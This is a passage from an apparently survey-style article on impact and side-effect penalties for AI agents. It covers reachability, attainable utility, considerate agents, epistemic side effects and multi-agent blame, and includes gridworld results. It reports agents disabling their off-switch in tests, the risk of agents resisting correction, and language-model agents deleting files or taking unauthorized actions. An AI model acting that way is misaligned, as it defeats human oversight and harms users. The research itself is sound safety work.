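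The penalty grows with each broken vase, but a weakness of the measure is that each one adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with any number of vases, breaking $k$ of them gives a penalty of $1-2^{-k}$, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would bring back some of the human help that the penalty was meant to replace.

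They tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure on small grids, with agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline and discounting, it led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, the agent did neither. In another test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It could push the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck permanently, or to a place from which it could move the box again. Relative reachability favored the recoverable position with every baseline, and the old measure failed to do so with any.

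These tests were easy partly because the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a performance function, which expressed the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. A designer who could write that function would not need a side-effect penalty. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a grid.

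### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward function, sees what goes wrong and corrects it. The correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked a factory's equipment. They reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably be able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. Spilling paint, for instance, makes it harder to pursue any goal that needs a clean floor.

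Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

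The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The sum in the denominator is the scale. Dividing by it keeps the weight of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 10 and 6 to an agent that does nothing now. If breaking a vase would change these values to 4 and 7, the penalty is $6+1=7$ and the scale is 16. With $\lambda=0.67$, the agent loses about 0.29 from its task reward.

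Turner and colleagues penalize the gain from 6 to 7 just as they would a loss, to keep the agent correctable. An agent that expects people to switch it off can pursue almost any goal better if it hides. A penalty on losses alone would allow that, because hiding only increases what the agent can attain. In an off-switch test by Krakovna and colleagues using the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in these measures left it alone.

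The penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller could capture carbon dioxide at no cost, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. They also describe a controller that is penalized for the total mass of a plant's waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of $\lambda$ would reverse that preference. AUP can in principle distinguish good changes from bad ones if the designer picks suitable auxiliary rewards, but then the designer again has to specify what matters.

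#### The gridworld experiments

In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues deliberately used uninformative auxiliary rewards. By default they used 30 reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. They tested AUP in five small grids, where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They also changed one design choice at a time.

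| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise inaction and a model for planning ahead | None |
| AUP without a model | Off-switch |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Vase on the belt |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase on the belt |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

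The most surprising result Turner and colleagues report is that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behavior. If the values of different reward functions were unrelated, it would probably take an enormous number of random draws to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". The result supports their view that what helps or hurts one goal tends to help or hurt many others, at least in grids of this size.

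The model-free agent failed the off-switch test because it compared acting and waiting over a single step. In this test, people shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma=0.996$. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1. An agent with a model can simulate continued waiting, predict the shutdown, and compute a penalty of about 250. Leaving the off-switch alone, the safety property that matters most for powerful systems, thus depended on the agent's ability to predict the consequences of inaction, and the planning agents in these experiments had perfect models.

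The table does not show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and penalized gains as well as losses. They claimed that AUP was more practical because it needs only a value function for each auxiliary reward, not a comparison of every pair of states.

They were also more optimistic than Armstrong and Levinstein about setting the weight. In the crate test, side effects appeared only as $\lambda$ became small, so a designer could apparently start high and lower it until the agent did its job. Scaling the penalty also sets an upper limit on $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. The agent therefore never finishes if $\lambda$ is above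 1. This limit applies to a grid with one goal worth 1, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that a more capable system could go from doing nothing to doing harm in a single step.

### Future tasks and the dispute over offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects in the first place. Their reason was that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task, which they drew at random from all possible goal states:

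$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is the value of starting that task from $s$, and $\beta$ is the weight. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

On its own, this reward leads to interference. The agent would take a person's food away because some future task might involve the food. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues introduced an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the extra reward only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, then in a world without chance the value is

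$$V_i^*=\gamma^{\max(n,n')}=\min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$$

The real agent can never get more than $\gamma^{n'}$, and it gets exactly that by doing nothing, so it can't increase the extra reward by interfering. In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the derivation also gave that older measure a justification it had lacked.

In grid tests, agents that computed the reward exactly and included the reference agent caused no side effects and no interference. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, but a neural-network approximation reduced side effects there from 3 per episode to about 1, and in a smaller puzzle from 2 to about 0.5. In the sushi test, the approximate agent interfered about 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues set $\beta$ to the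 highest value at which the agent still completed its current task (or, for the approximate agent, earned at least 90% of the reward). This is more realistic than their earlier method because a designer can observe whether the agent completes its task.

The reference agent does nothing from the start, so this method uses the inaction baseline, which had led an agent to put a vase back on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues defended the choice with an example in which people want offsetting. An agent has to open the front door of a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Closing the door does not reduce the penalty, because the vase will break by default once the door is open. With the inaction baseline, the vase is intact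 in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues accept both examples and explain the difference. Opening the door is a means to the task, and closing it afterwards is considerate. The vase staying whole is a consequence of the task and the reason somebody wanted the task done, so breaking it afterwards defeats the purpose. Neither baseline distinguishes the two cases, because stepwise inaction removes all incentive to offset and the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting.

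One suggestion was to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every state in which its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Many tasks also have no single moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to work out which facts follow from reaching the goal, and protecting only those from offsetting. This works for tasks with a clear goal state, but they have no version for other tasks and call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

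### When the true objective arrives late

By 2022, researchers had several penalties that worked on grids but no agreed statement of the problem they were meant to solve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposed one, called a delayed specification assistance game. A person knows the true reward function, while the agent has only a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over possible reward functions. At some later time, which the agent can't influence, the person reveals the true function in full, and the agent pursues it from then on. The problem is how the agent should behave before the function is revealed.

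Suppose the person has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the true reward at each step. Turner and colleagues proved that the agent does best if it maximizes

$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V(s)$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R(s)$ is the reward the agent expects now, averaged over the reward functions in $\mathcal D$. The other average, $\bar V(s)$, is how well it can expect to do from this state once it learns the true objective. A person who is likely to speak up soon makes it more valuable to keep options open. If the answer may never come, the agent should simply act on its best guess.

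This closely resembles AUP, and it explains what the weight $\lambda$ might represent. But Turner and colleagues could not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. Choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains as well as losses remained, in their words, "more of an art than a science".

They used the game to score AUP against an agent with no penalty in two of the 2019 grids. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true reward and then received credit for how well it could do from there. With 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, the results were mixed:

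| | Crate grid | Person grid |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on which AUP scored higher | 780 | 493 |
| Mean advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |

In the crate grid, AUP was clearly better than no penalty. In the grid with a person, it was no better on a typical draw of the reward function, although a few large wins raised its average. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the grids differed. The reason may be partly that a random reward function gives no particular weight to the person. When they scored the agents on reaching the goal without the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 in the crate grid and 495 in the person grid. When they reversed that reward, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20, so the agent could still serve either objective, which leaves the designer considerable room for error.

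The game describes good behavior, but Turner and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that a formal account of the right motives does not explain how to train them into an AI, which they considered the harder problem. They also noted that an agent that preserves its own power might do so by preventing people from correcting it. This can't happen in the game, because the person always gets to speak.

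### After 2022

Research on general penalties has continued, but the basic choices are still open. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals and still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse, an approach AUP's designers had rejected because of the off-switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP.

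The problem has moved from grids to real software, where language-model agents cause side effects as they edit files, send email and change system settings. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. These cases are dangerous because the completed task reassures the user. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. When the request was ambiguous, the agents took unauthorized actions in 38.8% of runs. Models that were about equally good at the tasks differed widely in how often they did such damage.

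Several recent restraints for these agents forbid specific actions instead of measuring impact. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained with a penalty for breaking stated rules, such as reading a record before changing it and not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell to nearly zero and the agents remained successful. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a standard that lets software suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The guard uses the old idea of reversibility, but the labels and rules are the kind of lists that alignment researchers expected to fail. They may work well for office software, where a few rules cover many accidents. Success on office tasks does not test the original argument, which was about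 systems that can do things nobody thought to put on a list.

Developers also use a general restraint that doesn't measure the state of the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists keeping the trained agent's behavior close to that of an earlier version and stopping training early as two common ways to limit the damage from a flawed reward. The first has the same structure as an impact penalty, with a weight and a baseline, but its baseline is the earlier version's behavior. Developers can use it without defining a side effect, but it doesn't protect against harm that the earlier version would have caused.

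A more basic criticism, from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still go wherever it could before, so it receives almost no penalty, even if it has locked somebody out of their home.

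## A third view: side effects as losses to other agents

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* defines negative side effects by what other agents can no longer do, whereas relative reachability and AUP measure the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is good or bad depends on whom it affects. Their example is a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf. The robot loses nothing, but shorter agents may no longer be able to reach the tool.

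An incomplete objective usually leaves several ways to succeed, and the agent picks the one that interferes least with other agents. It does this without negotiating with them or counting on their cooperation. Klassen and colleagues compare this with roommates who each cook alone but leave the shared kitchen usable for whoever comes next.

### Fluent, goal and policy side effects

Their first definition doesn't involve other agents. A fluent side effect is a fact that a plan makes true or false although the goal didn't ask for the change. If $I$ is the initial state, $G$ the goal and $\delta(I,\pi)$ the state after plan $\pi$, a new fact $f$ is a fluent side effect when

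$$f\in\delta(I,\pi),\quad f\notin I,\quad f\notin G$$

A fact that was true at the start and is false at the end also counts.

In the room example, pushing the box straight across has two fluent side effects: the box is no longer on the left, and the vase is no longer whole. The detour has only the first, which no successful plan can avoid, so a planner that minimizes the number of side effects will save the vase. This measure uses the starting state as its baseline, which can't lead to interference in classical planning because only the agent changes the world. A broken vase and a moved chair count as equally bad unless a designer gives them different weights.

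A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but can't reach it after the plan. The planner receives a set $H$ of pairs, each consisting of a possible goal $\hat G$ and the agent $i$ that might pursue it, with a weight $w$ for each pair. It looks for a plan that achieves its own goal with the lowest score

$$\sum_{(\hat G,i)\in H} w(\hat G,i)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,i \text{ can no longer reach } \hat G\,\bigr]$$

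where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If each weight is the probability that this agent will act next and want this goal, the best plan is the one least likely to block the next agent. A designer can also give weight to goals that nobody is likely to pursue, in order to preserve people's freedom to choose them.

This score doesn't measure inconvenience. If a robot moves the bread to another cupboard, a roommate can still make toast, but a roommate who follows a fixed routine will open the wrong cupboard. Klassen and colleagues say a plan has a policy side effect when another agent's existing policy would have reached its goal before the plan but fails afterward. If a plan makes a goal unreachable, every policy that would have reached it now fails, so a goal side effect is also a policy side effect for those policies. A policy side effect can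 occur without a goal side effect, as when the fixed routine fails but the roommate could still make toast by looking in the other cupboard.

### The truck and the animals

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot truck that has to cross a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals.

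The truck can also clean up to three cells. In one plan, it cleans selected cells along its way, leaving the beaver a path to the tree and the raccoon a path to the fountain. The wood remains out of reach, so with equal weights the goal score falls from 3 to 1. But the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned, so this plan has two policy side effects.

### Turning side effects into action costs

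To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate each problem into a new one that an existing cost-minimizing planner can solve. They call this translation a compilation. For fluent side effects, it works as follows:

1. The agent acts as usual until it reaches its goal, then performs a special "end" action that rules out further ordinary actions.
2. For every fact outside the goal, the planner must then perform one of two bookkeeping actions. A "tick" is available only if the fact has its original truth value and costs nothing. A "cross" is available only if the fact has changed and costs 1.
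3. The new problem is solved once the planner has ticked or crossed every such fact.

A plan's total cost equals its number of fluent side effects, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest. Ordinary actions have zero cost in the new problem, so the planner will take a detour of any length to preserve a single fact. The slack method, by contrast, prioritizes the task. Klassen and colleagues leave definitions that account for action costs to future work.

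The compilation for policy side effects gives each possible policy a tick and a cross. It decides whether a tick is available by working backwards through the other agent's plan, an operation called regression. Suppose the raccoon's last action is to step from cell A to the fountain. That step will succeed if the raccoon is at A and the fountain's cell is free of oil. Applying the same reasoning to the step before gives the conditions under which the last two steps would succeed, and so on. The planner may tick the policy if the truck leaves the world in a state that meets any of these conditions.

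For goal side effects, no plan is given in advance, so the planner has to look for one, in effect solving every other agent's problem as well as its own. Once the truck has reached the factory, a "clone" action stores a copy of the state. The planner then acts as each animal in turn and tries to reach that animal's goal, restoring the stored state after each attempt. If it succeeds, it may mark the goal with a tick; otherwise it must mark it with a cross, which carries a penalty.

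The results for the truck were as follows:

| Planning method | Facts changed | Animals' policies broken | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Fewest fluent side effects | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Fewest policy side effects | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 s |
| Fewest goal side effects | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

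Minimizing change preserved four more facts but helped none of the animals, which is the paper's best evidence for considering effects on other agents directly. In another test problem, a plan with fewer fluent side effects even blocked a goal that the standard plan left achievable.

The rise from 0.5 to 38 seconds partly reflects a change of planner, since the first planner couldn't handle the goal compilation. The 6.5-second method may also have been the better choice. A plan that breaks only one policy can block at most one of the corresponding goals, so if both tests used the same three goals, the faster method protected the animals' goals equally well in about a sixth of the time.

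Klassen and colleagues also adapted three standard planning domains, bringing the total to 12 problems. Standard planning blocked at least one goal in only five of them, and three of those five were versions of the same storage problem. The goal-preserving method blocked goals only in the truck problem. The researchers caution that these numbers depend heavily on the details of each domain. The current program also scales poorly on the storage problems. When every object had two irrelevant duplicates, compiling the problem took about 50 seconds instead of about 1.

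The method has other limits, most of which Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that other agents act only after the truck has finished, whereas real animals would be moving at the same time. The planner considers only the next goal someone might pursue, not a series of goals, and it ignores the effects other agents might have on each other. It also needs a description of the world detailed enough to represent the harm. Finally, somebody has to supply $H$, and an agent that protects the listed goals may do more damage to goals missing from the list. $H$ could in principle include every possible goal, but the planner would then have to check them all.

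### A considerate learner

The truck's planner needs a complete model of every action. *Be Considerate*, which Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and two colleagues presented at the main conference on autonomous agents in 2022, carries the idea over to an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent receives extra reward when it finishes, according to how well off it leaves the others:

$$r'(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[2pt] \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

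Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and a terminal state is one in which its task is over. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent values its own reward and other agents' prospects. The agent calculates $F$ using a probability distribution over value functions $V$, which represents its uncertainty about who will come next and what they will want.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider three versions of $F$. The agent can maximize the average of $V(s')$, the worst case, or the average of $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state. The last version penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off but gives it no credit for leaving them better off.

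In one example, six agents enter a room from different doors, one at a time, to play with a doll. With the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. With the third version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

They compared the average version with an agent that has no extra reward and with an agent based on the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, which plans as if it will do the next task itself. In a simulated kitchen, one cook worked first and another worked afterwards. The first number in each cell is the extra steps the first cook took, and the second is the extra steps the next cook needed as a result.

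| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Based on the agent's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Based on the next agent's prospects | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, both agents with an extra reward closed the fridge so that the food wouldn't spoil. In the peanut test, the next cook had an allergy, and only the considerate agent took the two steps needed to disinfect the kitchen. In the salt test, the agent that planned for its own future put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. In the last test, both agents turned on an oven they didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

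The two agents behaved differently because the one based on future tasks wrongly assumed that the next cook would be as tall as itself and have no allergy, while the considerate agent knew exactly what the next cook valued. The first agent also lacked the reference agent that Krakovna and colleagues had added to prevent interference, but that omission doesn't explain the difference. The kitchen tests show how useful it is to know what the next cook values, but not how an agent could acquire that knowledge.

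Giving more weight to other agents doesn't always lead to a better outcome. In a larger grid, two agents, one after the other, had to collect materials and enter a factory using the same key. With $\alpha_2=0$, the first agent left with the key, so the second couldn't finish. With a small positive value, the first agent returned the key on its way out. With a large value, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent, though the loss outweighed the benefit. In another test, an agent that gave great weight to a neighbor's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

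The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* also dealt with agents that act at the same time. The considerate agent then receives a share of the others' reward at every step, rather than a single bonus at the end. With $\alpha_1=1$ and one key between two agents, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
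| From about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile if the first agent gives the second's reward more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. Letting the second agent use the key first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent waits only if it values the other's reward more than its own. This version removes the assumption that others act only afterwards, but the second agent still follows a fixed policy and can't respond to what the first one learns.

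Two difficulties remain in both versions. The bonus at the end can become a penalty if the agent has done harm, which can give the agent a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when every step has a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted and it is always possible to finish. They have no general solution to the second difficulty, that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If one person's reward function uses numbers a hundred times larger than another's, a considerate agent will mostly serve that person unless someone adjusts the weights.

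### Side effects on what people know

A considerate agent can leave every object within reach and still cause trouble if people don't know where the objects are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended the idea to epistemic side effects, which are changes to others' knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. A robot may create a false belief by eating the cake that somebody expects to find after dinner, or leave people ignorant by moving things to places they don't know about.

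True beliefs can also be harmful. In one example, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and doesn't know that going there during a pandemic is unsafe. If his virtual assistant tells him the mall is open, he may go and catch the disease. A rule against creating false beliefs would not prevent this.

The method again rewards the robot for the next person's prospects, but these now depend on what the person knows as well as on the physical state. A kitchen in which the dishes have moved is worth less to someone who doesn't know they have moved. Klassen and colleagues therefore replace $V(s')$ with $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is everything the person has observed so far. The person chooses actions based on $h$, but the results of those actions depend on the actual state $s'$.

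They tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where the person couldn't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot at work. The table shows the extra cost to the person.

| Robot | Person wants dishes | Person wants utensils | Person wants dishes and checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers what the person has observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Considers only its own task | 7 | 0 | task impossible | 10 | 8 |
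| Assumes the person sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

In the first three tests, the robot didn't know whether the person would want dishes or utensils. The robot that considered the person's observations put each item back in its original cupboard because the person would look there first. This had a cost of 4 to the robot. The robot that assumed the person could see everything moved all the items to the cupboard closest to the person's route. This did little damage, but only because the person also expected to find the dishes in that cupboard.

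The methods differ more clearly in the last two tests. In one, a robot that took the shortest path knocked over a wet-floor warning sign, and the person slipped. In the other, a robot that left a cupboard open revealed some food, and the person ate it without knowing it had expired. The robot that considered what the person would observe went around the sign and closed the cupboard.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, so these tests demonstrate the method but are not evidence that a robot could predict real people. The method also doesn't represent beliefs explicitly. It can penalize a false belief only if the belief leads the person to do worse, so it doesn't penalize a lie with no practical consequences. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether false beliefs are bad in themselves. Klassen and colleagues leave this question open and give the tooth fairy as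 an example of a lie that many people accept.

### Harm that no agent causes alone

An agent can check its own plan for losses to others, find none, and still contribute to harm. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor leaves room for people to pass, but several such robots together may block the corridor. Two papers from the planning community consider teams like this, where each robot alone would be harmless. Unlike the truck, these robots belong to one cooperative system, so they can share responsibility for preventing the harm.

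The difficulty is that the penalty depends on what the robots do together, while each robot plans its own task separately. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, assume that only small groups of neighbors cause harm jointly. In their example, robots in adjacent rooms make a loud noise if they push boxes over certain floors at the same time. The total penalty is then a sum over groups:

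$$R_N(s,a)=\sum_{l}R_l(s_l,a_l)$$

where $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of the robots in group $l$. One member of each group keeps a record of how harmful the group's joint actions have turned out to be. At every step, each robot rules out actions that would hurt its own task by more than its slack allows. The robots then exchange messages to find the least harmful combination of the actions that remain.

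A simulator learns the penalties from people who approve or disapprove of joint actions. Choudhury and colleagues report that, in simulated box-pushing and painting tasks with five or six robots, coordination reduced side effects more than methods in which the robots learned separately, including one that divided each group's penalty equally. They assume that the human feedback contains no errors, that harm follows immediately, and that the designer knows which robots can affect each other.

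Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a central monitor instead of messages between robots. The robots first plan their tasks separately, and the monitor calculates the penalty for the combined result. It then asks how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf, while everything else stayed the same. Robot $i$'s share of the blame is

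$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s),\qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\Bigl(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Bigr)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the reachable alternatives for that robot, $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The comparison varies only features that bear on the harm. If it also varied the robot's position, for example, it could assign blame for something unrelated to the size of the shelves.

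Suppose two robots incur a joint penalty of 10, the maximum. The first could have reduced it to 2 by taking a smaller shelf, and the second had no better option. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their values of $b$ are 9 and 5, so the first robot receives a penalty of about 6.4 and the second about 3.6. The first robot receives more of the blame because it could have prevented more of the harm, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian intended, but the second still receives more than a third even though it could not have prevented any.

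Each robot then plans again with its own penalty, keeping its task as the first priority. Since the blame is calculated from the original plans, the new plans could cause harm that the monitor has not assessed. A statistical model predicts the penalties for new situations to reduce this risk without repeating the whole calculation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots, and report that changing only some robots' plans reduced side effects. The monitor needs information in advance about which combined states are harmful, either from its designers or from human feedback.

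## What the agent must know about the world

To avoid breaking a vase, a robot needs some way to tell which moves would break it. This information comes from the robot's description of the world with locked features, from a record of what people disliked with a learned penalty, and from a model of what the robot can still do after a move with relative reachability. The constructed example below, which appears in none of the papers, applies these three methods and the fluent-preserving planner to the same room.

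### One vase and two routes

A robot has to get from one end of a five-cell corridor to the other, which takes four steps. A vase stands between the second and third cells, and the robot will permanently break it by squeezing through. A side passage of five more cells joins the two ends of the corridor, giving a harmless route of six steps. The robot gets a reward of −1 for each step, 0 for waiting and 10 for arriving. Without discounting, the total reward is 6 for the direct route and 4 for the detour.

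Under the locked-feature method of Zhang and colleagues, the robot must not change the vase without a person's permission, so it takes the six-step detour. If the person wouldn't have minded the vase breaking, two of those steps were unnecessary, so the robot's possible regret is 2. Asking one question removes this regret, because the robot either gets permission to use the gap or learns that the detour was right. The method works here only because the robot's model includes the vase as a feature and specifies exactly which moves break it.

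A robot that learns a penalty from feedback can know less about the world. If a person has objected to the step through the gap, the robot records a penalty for that step and looks for the least harmful route within its slack, which here is the most task value it may give up over the whole route. The detour is worth 2 less than the gap route, so the robot needs a slack of at least 2 to take it. With a slack of 1.9, it goes through the gap and breaks the vase, however large the recorded penalty, because the task has priority.

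Relative reachability needs no feedback. The state consists of the robot's cell and the condition of the vase, which gives $10\times 2=20$ states. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is whole and only 10 once it is broken. With undiscounted reachability, the penalty for breaking it is

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{20}\bigl[\,10\,(1-0)+10\,(1-1)\,\bigr]=\frac12$$

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs this penalty only once, because at every later step the vase is already broken whether the robot acts or waits. Ordinary steps incur no penalty because the robot can retrace them. The gap route is now worth $6-\lambda/2$ and the detour is still worth 4, so the robot takes the detour when $\lambda$ exceeds 4. Adding harmless detail doesn't change this result. For example, a door that the robot can open and close at will would double the number of states but leave the penalty at one half.

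The fluent-preserving planner of Klassen and colleagues counts the facts that a plan changes. Both routes change the fact that the robot is at the start, but only the gap route also changes the fact that the vase is whole. The planner therefore prefers the detour, however long it is, because ordinary actions have zero cost in the compiled problem. Their goal-preserving planner favors the detour only if one of the other agents' goals on its list requires a whole vase.

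If the detour took $n$ extra steps instead of two, the robot would need a slack of at least $n$ or a $\lambda$ above $2n$. Both numbers limit how many extra steps the robot will take to protect the vase, and a designer has to choose that limit without knowing what the robot will encounter. The fluent-preserving planner would accept a detour of any length.

### When there is no detour

Now suppose somebody bricks up the side passage. The reachability penalty changes, although the vase is the same. Only five cells remain, so there are ten states, since the vase can be intact or broken for each cell. The robot can no longer reach the far end with the vase intact, so breaking the vase cuts off only two states, the first and second cells with the vase intact. The penalty falls from one half to $2/10=0.2$, and the gap route gives a total of $6-0.2\lambda$. A robot with $\lambda=5$, which took the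 detour before, now goes through the gap and ends with a total of 5. A robot would stay at the start only if $\lambda$ were above 30.

The vase's owner loses as much as before, but the robot had fewer options to lose.

| Method | What the robot does when every route breaks the vase |
|---|---|
| Locked features with questions | Asks; crosses if the person permits it, and otherwise stops and reports that no safe route exists |
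| Learned penalty with a slack | Crosses without asking if the slack is below 6; may stay at the start if it is larger |
| Relative reachability | Crosses without asking if $\lambda$ is below 30; stays at the start if it is larger |
| Fluent-preserving plan | Crosses without asking, because a plan must reach the goal |

The first row describes the later method of Zhang and colleagues, the only one here in which the robot tells anyone about the problem. In the second row, the three-step calculation of the slack returns infinity when no harmless route exists, so the robot could satisfy the rule by never moving.

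Small changes would let the other robots communicate more with people. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of just subtracting it from the reward. Before the robot moves, the fluent-preserving planner works out which facts its plan will change, so a person could check that list first.

### When the state leaves out the vase

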